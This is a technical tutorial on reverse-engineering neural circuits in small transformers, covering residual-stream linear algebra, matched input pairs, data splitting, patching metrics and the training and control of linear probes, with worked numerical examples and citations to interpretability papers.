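# Reverse-engineering a simple neural circuit: from linear probes to tested circuits

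## What a circuit is, and the vectors and matrices needed to study one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small set of the network's internal parts and the connections between them that produces one particular behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that has already appeared in a text. One person can find and test a circuit in a small model. The same steps are useful to someone who only wants to judge whether a published circuit is supported by tests or just by a suggestive picture.

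To reverse-engineer a circuit, researchers first choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some quantity from the network's internal numbers, and test whether the network itself uses the information the probe relies on. Next, they locate the parts involved, then the connections between them. They intervene on the network to check that these parts and connections account for the behaviour, and test whether the result holds with different data or a new training run. Finally, they work out what each part computes.

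Most of the vocabulary comes from three papers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks without changing the networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the weights between neurons. They found neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. When they set such weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, by rewriting its equations to separate the contribution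 of each part.

### Inside a small transformer

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a learned table. Each layer then has a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each of these parts computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. No part overwrites the stream, so its final value at a position is a plain sum:

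h_final = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The last matrix, the unembedding, multiplies h_final to give the logits. The weights are the entries of all the model's matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one place while it processes one input, so activations vary from input to input. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, a layer typically had 12 heads working with 64 numbers each, and the stream had 12 × 64 = 768 numbers.

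An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron may have a meaning of its own. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. If it were rotated, and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Single entries of the stream therefore have no special status, so analysts look for meaningful directions instead.

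Layer normalisation complicates this sum by rescaling the vector to a standard size before each part of the model reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, leaving one scaling factor for each position and each read. The vector is still a sum of contributions, but contributions that pass through different layers cannot be compared directly without accounting for this factor.

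Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head does two jobs, with a separate matrix for each. The query-key matrix, W_QK, sets where the head takes information from. For a destination position i with stream vector x_i, and a position j at or before it with vector x_j, the head computes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

where d is the head's own dimension, 64 in the models above. A softmax over the available positions turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j) that sum to 1. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The value-output matrix, W_OV, sets what the head carries. At position i the head adds to the stream

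the sum over j of A(i, j) W_OV x_j

Working code never forms the two matrices W_QK and W_OV. It stores four thinner ones, for queries, keys, values and output, and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V are their products. The products would be slow to run, but they compute the same function and are easier to study. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two jobs separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with the attention weights fixed at those values. In an attention-only model, leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity comes from choosing where to attend. Formulas in other papers may follow a different convention. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language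 Models*, write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the products.

### Circuits, and the difference between decodable and used

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network made up of features, which they took to be directions in a layer's activations, and the weights between them. Rai and colleagues recount how later work on transformers loosened this definition to allow whole attention heads or MLP layers as nodes. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that the subgraph cause the behaviour, which rules out parts that are merely active at the same time. The term is fuzzy, as Nanda says in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, because nearly every part of a network contributes a little to any output. The edge of a circuit therefore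 depends on which contributions the analyst considers small enough to ignore. In practice, a circuit is a claim that certain parts and connections produce a behaviour, together with an account of what each one does, so a list of important heads is not enough.

The standard example of a circuit has two attention heads. Given the tokens "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", a small transformer predicts "urs". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into the stream at "urs" that the token before it was "D". This information connects it to an induction head in a later layer. At the second "D", the induction head's query-key matrix gives high scores to positions marked as following a "D", so the head attends to "urs", and its value-output matrix raises the logit of "urs". Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as this account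 predicts, because the first head has to write before the second can read.

Finding a circuit requires distinguishing the information a probe can decode from the information the network uses. Information is *decodable* from an activation if a probe can predict it from that activation, and it is *used* if altering it inside the network changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, but either can be true without the other.

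A probe can decode information from a network that has never been trained. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network before training, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The network had not learned to do anything with a digit's identity, even though a probe could read it. The random layers had put information already in the input into a form that a linear classifier could pick up. They had not added any, since a layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives.

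Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what a trained network used. They took a vision transformer, which treats squares of an image as tokens, and trained it further until it counted up to ten objects without error. They measured decodability with probes and tested what the network used with patching, which means copying an activation from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those tokens did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying an object token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

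When the source image had three objects and the target had one, patching the shared object's middle-layer activations raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. Something in those activations affects the count. But if they stored the count, even in some hidden form, patching them should have produced 3, so that hypothesis fails by the definition above. The study covers 20 image pairs and a single trained model, which is enough to show that one property can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

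Some evidence suggests that the gap is common in language models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It ranked the features once by how closely they matched a probe's weights, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features that closely matched the probe's weights had little effect on the answer. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that probes are most useful for producing hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with interventions.

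### The linear algebra

An activation made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length 1 in that space. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of an activation with a direction is the activation's coordinate along that direction, and a linear probe with a single output computes just this, up to a scale and an added constant. Take the activation h = (3, 1) and the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The score is

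w · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The projection of h onto w is the portion of h that lies along w, here 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it removes the direction from the activation:

h − (w · h) w = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The score of what is left is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. If w does not have length 1, the vector to subtract is ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. Without the division by w · w, the subtraction removes too much or too little. A probe along w can no longer detect the information, but a copy of it could remain along another direction.

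**Variance and principal components.** The variance along a direction measures how much activations differ in that direction across inputs. It is calculated by finding each input's coordinate along the direction and taking the variance of those coordinates over a dataset. Suppose four inputs give the activations (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), whose mean is zero. Their coordinates along w are 2.6, 3, −2.6 and −3, so the variance is (6.76 + 9 + 6.76 + 9) / 4 = 7.88.

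The variance is greatest along the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), where it is 8. Along the perpendicular direction, (0.707, −0.707), it is 2. These two directions are the principal components of the dataset. In general, the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance after the mean is subtracted, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variances along the components add up to the total variance, which is 10 here. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated across the dataset, so an analyst can treat each one separately. Barez and colleagues trace the use of principal components in this field to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied the technique to the internal states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences.

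**Rank and singular values.** For the weights, the matching tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's coordinate along a direction v, multiplies it by a non-negative number σ (the singular value), and writes the result along a direction u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of independent directions it can pass on. For a table with one centred activation per row, the v's are the principal components, and the variance along each is σ² divided by the number of rows.

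Rank matters because attention heads are narrow. In a 768-dimensional stream, W_OV has 589,824 entries, but for a 64-dimensional head its rank is at most 64, because everything the head moves has to pass through 64 numbers. The head therefore moves nothing from at least 704 perpendicular input directions.

For example, in a two-dimensional stream, a head of dimension 1 might have the row (0.6, 0.8) as its value matrix and the column (0, 2) as its output matrix. Their product W_OV has the rows (0, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), and its only non-zero singular value is 2. For h = (3, 1), the value matrix gives the coordinate 2.6, and the output matrix doubles it and writes it along the second axis, giving (0, 5.2). W_OV maps (1.44, −1.08) to zero.

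Suppose a quantity of interest lies along (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to w. A probe in that direction reads 1.8 from h, but changing that number would not change what this head moves. The head's query-key matrix or other parts of the model might still read the direction. If none does, the information is decodable but unused. It can also stay in the stream to the end, since whatever one part adds remains until another part cancels it.

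The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in any matrix, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would recognise. Nanda warns that even directions that do make sense might be entirely different if someone retrained the model.

Measuring how much activations vary along a probe's direction can reveal a bad probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which they could calculate exactly what the network should track and what it should output after any edit. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the tracked quantity with about a fortieth of the error of a probe that penalised large weights. But the activations hardly varied along the ordinary probe's directions (a variance of about 0.00000001, against 5.1 for the penalised probe), and when the researchers edited activations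 along those directions, the output missed its target by about a hundred times as much as it did with the penalised probe. A network could in principle use a low-variance direction, so the check isn't conclusive, but it takes one line of code and is worth running before building a circuit on a probe.

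## Choosing the behaviour, the network and the measurement

### A behaviour narrow enough to explain

How hard a circuit is to find depends a lot on what the analyst chooses to study. A good first behaviour is narrow, has one right answer for every input, and is performed almost without error on inputs the network never saw in training. Bau Lab's *Week 8*, a course unit from a research group at Northeastern University, starts its workflow with a precise definition of the behaviour and a few minimal test cases. For example, "outputs the largest digit in a list" is suitable because a one-line program can give the right answer and generate as many inputs as needed, while "does arithmetic" is too broad to test.

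Near-ceiling accuracy matters because a network that is right 60% of the time may be using part of an algorithm, a few rules of thumb, or a memorised table, and the analyst won't know which to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give a chosen digit of a number written in another base, and checked that the models reached 99.83% accuracy on unseen combinations of number and base before interpreting them. They chose arithmetic because language and vision tasks are rarely specified precisely enough for anyone to write down a candidate algorithm.

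It helps to write down at least two candidate algorithms before looking inside the network. For example, a transformer with a single attention layer that outputs the largest digit in a list might have a head that gives nearly all its attention to the largest digit and copies it to the output. Or the head might attend evenly to every digit, with larger digits writing larger vectors into the residual stream, so that the largest outweighs the rest. Either algorithm could give the right answer on almost every list. But if we add more 3s to a list whose maximum is 7, the output scores should barely change under the first algorithm, while under the second each extra 3 should narrow the gap between the scores for 7 and 3. Writing down both algorithms first helps the analyst choose an experiment that distinguishes them, and makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards to fit the observed attention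 pattern.

### Which network to study

Training a network from scratch gives the most control. The researcher knows all the training data, can repeat the run with different seeds, and can compare the result with an untrained copy. But the network does only one thing, so findings about its circuit may not apply to models that do thousands.

The usual alternative is a small pretrained language model, most often GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its best-known circuit is for indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the park. John gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token, the names and sentence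 template vary in controlled ways, and there are published findings to compare against. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right in that study, which left enough errors to study failure, the paper's subject. Someone who wants to explain the successes has to say so and specify which prompts the claim covers.

A famous circuit is a poor test of an AI agent that does interpretability, or of a human beginner who has read the paper, because either may recall the published answer instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit, down to individual head numbers, and crediting the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, left the indirect-object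 task out of their benchmark for this reason.

### Networks with a known circuit

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that produces networks whose circuits are known in advance, unlike those of GPT-2 or a network trained from scratch. Its input is a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Operations on one position at a time become MLP layers, and operations that gather values from other positions become attention heads. Tracr draws the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into a block of weights, and assigns the blocks to layers. It then gives every variable its own perpendicular directions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

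One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages those numbers. For the input x, a, c, x the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Compiled networks are too tidy to be a fair test, though. Most of their weights are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to follow the compiled circuits. They gave the new network more heads than the compiled one, and assigned each head and MLP layer of the circuit to a counterpart in the same layer, picking the heads at random. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

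- **Wrong answers.** With no intervention, the output should match the compiled network's.
- **Wrong response to a swap inside the circuit.** Run the program on x, a, c, x, but replace its "is this an x?" values with those from a, x, x, x. The output at the last position should change from 1/2 to 3/4. When the trainer copies the matching MLP activation between runs of the new network, its output should change in the same way.
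- **Any response to a swap outside the circuit.** Copying an unassigned head's activation from another run should leave the answer at 1/2.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty to an existing method. Without it, networks passed the swap test while parts outside the supposed circuit still affected the answer. The team trained each of their 16 main networks until it scored 100% on both swap tests with validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified indirect-object circuit.

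The answer key can omit parts that the model uses. The third penalty only stops parts outside the circuit from *varying* in ways that matter, so a head outside the circuit can still add the same useful vector on every input. Replacing that head's activation with its average keeps the vector, while replacing it with zero removes it. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that only circuit parts mattered under average replacement, but some others mattered under zero replacement.

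InterpBench argues that a method that fails on its small networks won't work on large ones either. That seems too strong for methods that estimate effects from gradients, because the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly as a side effect of training to 100% accuracy. InterpBench is still the best place to practise the whole procedure, because a beginner can check afterwards whether the circuit was right.

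### Matched input pairs

Most of the later steps compare a clean input with a corrupted one, which closely matches the clean input but has a different answer. The comparison finds only the parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country each leads. This swap finds parts that distinguish the two people but misses parts that only establish that the answer is a country.

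They list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object prompt, and each one traces something different. For the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary":

| Corrupted prompt | New answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | The answer's name |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
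| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |

The second and third rows distinguish a head that tracks a name from one that tracks a place in the sentence. Both prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that position 5 means the same thing in each. Their answers should also differ, because otherwise a successful swap won't change the answer. Darade and Thorat matched each test input with three others, one differing only in the number, one only in the base and one only in the digit position, and required the answer to change each time.

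Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a token's embedding, to avoid writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this can break the mechanism under study. On clean indirect-object prompts, the heads that copy out the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Adding noise to the repeated name made them split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Replacing the repeated name with the other one kept the normal pattern but swapped the names' roles.

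The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. Replacing the repeated name did not reveal most of the three copying heads, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every method tried. Trying more than one kind of pair is therefore worthwhile before deciding that a part does nothing.

### Splitting the data

Splitting examples at random into training and test sets often puts near-copies in both. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on probes that predict whether a language model's answers about scientists are correct. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level. One probe on a Llama model scored 0.904 when questions were split at random, but 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both sets, because it had partly learned about particular scientists.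 The score of a different method on the same model fell by only 0.009.

The training and test sets have to be split by the factor the label depends on. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text dataset that held out whole families of examples from training. No test example appeared word for word in training, but all 114,321 test rows contained a phrase that did, and the label depended on that phrase.

Matched pairs need particular care because their members are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe will tend to give the test item its partner's label. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), this reduced accuracy to 0.244, well below chance, compared with 0.56 when pairs stayed together. Leakage isn't inevitable, but checking for it requires running the stricter split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept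 all variants of each base problem on the same side of the split, and its scores changed by at most 0.003.

When inputs vary in several factors, a test set can hold out combinations of values or the values themselves. Darade and Thorat reserved 100 of their 1,000 numbers and 5 of their 29 bases for testing, and the same again for validation. Of the 29,000 combinations, 500 were for testing, 500 for validation and 28,000 for training. The training set included test numbers paired with training bases, so every test number and test base also appeared in training, though never together. Holding out the values themselves would mean dropping every training combination that contains a held-out number or base, which leaves 800 × 19 = 15,200 for training.

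When testing the network, it is often better to hold out combinations of values than individual values. If every value has its own token, a network that never saw a token in training has no useful embedding for it, so we would learn nothing about the algorithm from its failure. A probe is trained on a network that has already learned every value, so it can and should be tested on values that were not in the probe's training data. Darade and Thorat split their probe data at random, so the same numbers and bases could appear in both the training and test sets, and their probe scores may be somewhat too high.

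### Choosing the measure

The logit difference is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, usually the corrupted prompt's answer. It also equals ln(P(right) / P(wrong)), because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. Accuracy only records whether the right answer came first. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution P with the clean run's, over every token t:

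KL = the sum over t of P_clean(t) × ln(P_clean(t) / P(t))

Suppose a model chooses among three tokens, and heads A and B each add 2 to the logit of "Mary":

| | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | P(Mary) | Correct? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.94 | Yes | 0 |
| Without A | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Without A and B | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0.21 | No | 1.23 |

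Accuracy falls only when B is removed after A, so B appears responsible for the whole drop. If B were removed first, A would appear responsible instead. The logit difference falls by 2 each time, which is what each head contributed. Probability falls by 0.27 and then 0.45, although the heads are equally strong. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for exploratory work, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on the logit difference roughly add up. The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises the logits of all names equally.

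The logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery. If the clean run has a difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −3, a patch that breaks the model and makes all its logits equal gives 0, which appears to be halfway back to the clean run. Checking the two logits separately reveals the damage.

Probability can also hide parts that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, the original answer's probability in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, so patching could lower it by no more than that on average. Patching one head known to hurt performance lowered it by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold, but the head was detected using the logit difference. KL divergence captures changes in either direction, but it also captures changes unrelated to the task. Since all these measures come from the same run, recording several takes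 almost no extra compute. Accuracy is most useful at the end, to check whether a finished circuit still gets the answers right.

### Software and practice networks

TransformerLens is a common library for reading and editing a transformer's activations. As Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the new version wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it, and covers 48 architectures. It no longer folds layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights by default, so anyone following an older tutorial has to switch on compatibility mode to get the same processing. NDIF's *nnsight* does similar work on any PyTorch model and can run large models on remote machines. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT automates more of the process. It includes 13 circuit-finding algorithms and can build the corrupted half of a pair from a user's own data, but it was written for TransformerLens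 2.

Printing the tokens before the first experiment is worthwhile with any library. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a pipeline inserted the start-of-text token twice, and a probe on a Mistral model scored 0.534, about chance. Fixing the bug changed both the score and the choice of layer.

For practice, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks with starter notebooks. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) has a one-layer network that finds the largest digit and a two-layer network for numbers up to 99, which must first combine two digit tokens. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) has a 9,600-parameter network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. An analysis of this network by ericenouen, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, is useful for comparison after a serious attempt. The networks in *AlgZoo* are smaller, with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

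## Training a linear probe and ruling out chance

Training a linear probe takes a few lines of code. Most of the effort goes into finding out what the probe would have scored if the network had computed nothing of interest. That score is often well above the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two classes and 10% with ten.

### From activations to a score

The first step is to run the frozen network once on every prompt and save the residual stream at each layer and token position. A 12-layer model has 120 such sites for a ten-token prompt. For 1,000 prompts, the activations at each site form a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. The full set takes under 400 megabytes, so it can be stored and reused to train other probes without running the network again. Each site gets its own probe, fitted on the training prompts and scored on the held-out ones.

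Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this procedure to study a split in Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour. Given 100 requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as a message with an unkind premise, the model asked a clarifying question 42 times and responded in some other way 58 times. The probe was trained to predict which it would do from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, because later activations would have revealed the label through the response itself.

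Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a similar rule for probes that test whether a model saw a benchmark question during training. These probes may use activations only from tokens before the answer, because activations from the answer also reflect how well the model does on the question, which could be mistaken for familiarity.

Braun also rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training items to compute the scaling so that the test items don't affect the fit. Dividing each fitted weight by its column's standard deviation gives the corresponding direction in the original activation space.

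Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. In the data from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), an assistant should join a conversation at about 13% of the possible moments, so a probe that always predicts silence is right about 87% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

### Three ways to find the direction

**Logistic regression** is the usual choice when the labels are classes. It turns the score s = w · h + b into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and finds the w and b that minimise

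−(1/N) × the sum over items of ln P(correct label) + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of items and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form, with α chosen on separate development data. The second term is the L2 penalty, and it is essential when some w separates the training classes perfectly. In that case an item with a score of 2 on the correct side adds ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 to the sum. Doubling w and b cuts this to 0.018, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. For more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and a softmax replaces the sigmoid formula above.

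**Ridge regression** suits numerical quantities such as a count, and also works for two classes coded as +1 and −1. It minimises

the sum over items of (w · h − y)² + λ‖w‖²

If the activations are the rows of a matrix X, and the columns of X and the labels y both have mean zero, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The labels enter only at the end, so fitting a new set of labels takes one multiplication.

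**The difference of class means** is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other, so it needs no fitting. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed it from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

To see how the methods differ, suppose two items with label +1 have activations (1, 4) and (1, −2), and two with label −1 have (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). The first number in each pair equals the label, and the second is mostly unrelated to it.

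| Method | w | Items on the correct side |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0 | (1, 0) | 4 of 4 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | (0.48, 0.05) | 4 of 4 |
| Ridge, λ = 400 | (0.0098, 0.0090) | 2 of 4 |
| Difference of means | (2, 2) | 2 of 4 |

The difference of means ignores how activations vary within a class, so it also picks up the second number. Ridge regression approaches the same direction as the penalty λ grows, because λI dominates XᵀX and w becomes close to Xᵀy / λ, which is proportional to the difference of means.

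With few examples, however, the data may not be enough to estimate that variation. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts in half and computed a direction from each half using each method. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity (the dot product of the two unit vectors) of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the two ridge directions. Both methods predicted the other half's labels about equally well.

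The difference of means is therefore a good choice for a few dozen examples, and logistic or ridge regression with a tuned penalty is better for thousands. Stability alone isn't enough to recommend a method, because with unlimited data like the four points above, the difference of means would be perfectly stable and still misclassify many items. The penalty can also affect whether the probe finds a direction the network uses, as it did for the two probes Emneby and colleagues compared.

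### Why a perfect fit to the training data proves nothing

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane into two classes, however we label them, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square share a label and adjacent corners don't.

In d dimensions, the same guarantee holds for up to d + 1 points in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the others. To fit the labels of n points exactly, a probe must satisfy the equation w · h + b = y for each point. These n equations have d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. If n is at most d + 1, general position makes the equations independent, so they have a solution for every possible set of labels.

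Jalal-Kamali's probes had 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, which gives at most 100 equations in 8,193 unknowns (one weight per input, plus a bias). Such a probe could fit random labels perfectly, so we can't learn anything about the network from its training accuracy.

The study used nested cross-validation to get an honest score. Five-fold cross-validation splits the 100 prompts into five groups of 20, keeping the ratio of the two labels about the same in each. For each group in turn:

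1. Set the 20 prompts aside.
2. Split the other 80 again, and use these inner splits to find the penalty that predicts best.
3. Refit the probe on all 80 with that penalty.
4. Score it once on the 20.

Without the inner splits, the analyst would choose the penalty that worked best on the same prompts used for the final score. Some of that penalty's advantage would be luck, so the reported accuracy would be too high.

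Even an honest score on 100 items can beat 50% by chance. A permutation test measures how often. The analyst shuffles the labels among the items, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, and records the score. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler b / m is wrong. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so it has a 1 in m + 1 chance of scoring highest. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, b / m would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them. The number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles, p cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048.

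Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each of 20 layers. From layer 16 onward, the probe scored higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles, giving p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866.

Repeating everything for each shuffle is slow. With ten candidate penalties and five inner folds, one nested cross-validation takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 fits, so 201 labellings at 20 layers require over a million fits. Braun uses ridge regression to avoid this. With the penalty fixed, each held-out prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the activations, so one computation per layer is enough, and each shuffle then needs only one matrix-vector product. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 items and 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

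### Controls for what the probe might be reading

A small p-value means that the activations carry some information about the label, but not necessarily that the network did anything to produce that information. Each control below tests a different mundane explanation for a high probe score.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The probe is fitting noise |
| Give each word a random label of its own | The probe is memorising words |
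| Probe an untrained network of the same shape | The architecture alone makes the label readable |
| Probe the raw input | The label was already easy to read from the input |
| Keep related items on one side of the split | The probe is recognising near-copies |

Shuffling labels to estimate chance accuracy works only if the shuffled data resemble the real data in every respect except the one being tested. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and all ten share a label. Shuffling the 1,000 labels one by one treats the paraphrases as independent items, so chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the paraphrases are nearly identical, there are really only 100 independent items, and the standard deviation is closer to 0.05. An accuracy of 0.56 is then just over one standard deviation above chance, rather than nearly four.

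The solution is to shuffle labels by family, so that all items in a family share a label after shuffling. This also reveals whether paraphrases of one question appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, a probe trained on the shuffled labels will still score well, because it can identify the question and apply the label it learned in training. Shuffling labels item by item would not reveal this overlap.

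*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a version of this control for networks that track a changing state through a sequence. It swapped whole label sequences between inputs, which kept any link between label and position. On a bracket-matching task, position alone predicted the state 24.23% of the time. The control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32% accuracy, and the real probes reached 100%.

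The families held out for testing can be broad. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could read properties such as intention from a model's activations as it judged who was to blame in a story. The stories covered eight types of scenario, and each fold held out one entire type, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar plot.

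**Control tasks**

A probe can score well on new sentences by memorising a label for each word. "The" is always an article, so a probe that can identify the word will get its part of speech right even if the network doesn't represent articles as a category. Ordinary shuffling doesn't detect this, because it gives the same word different labels in different places, which leaves the probe no consistent label to memorise.

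Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The only way to do well on this control task is to memorise the assignments. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks:

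| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

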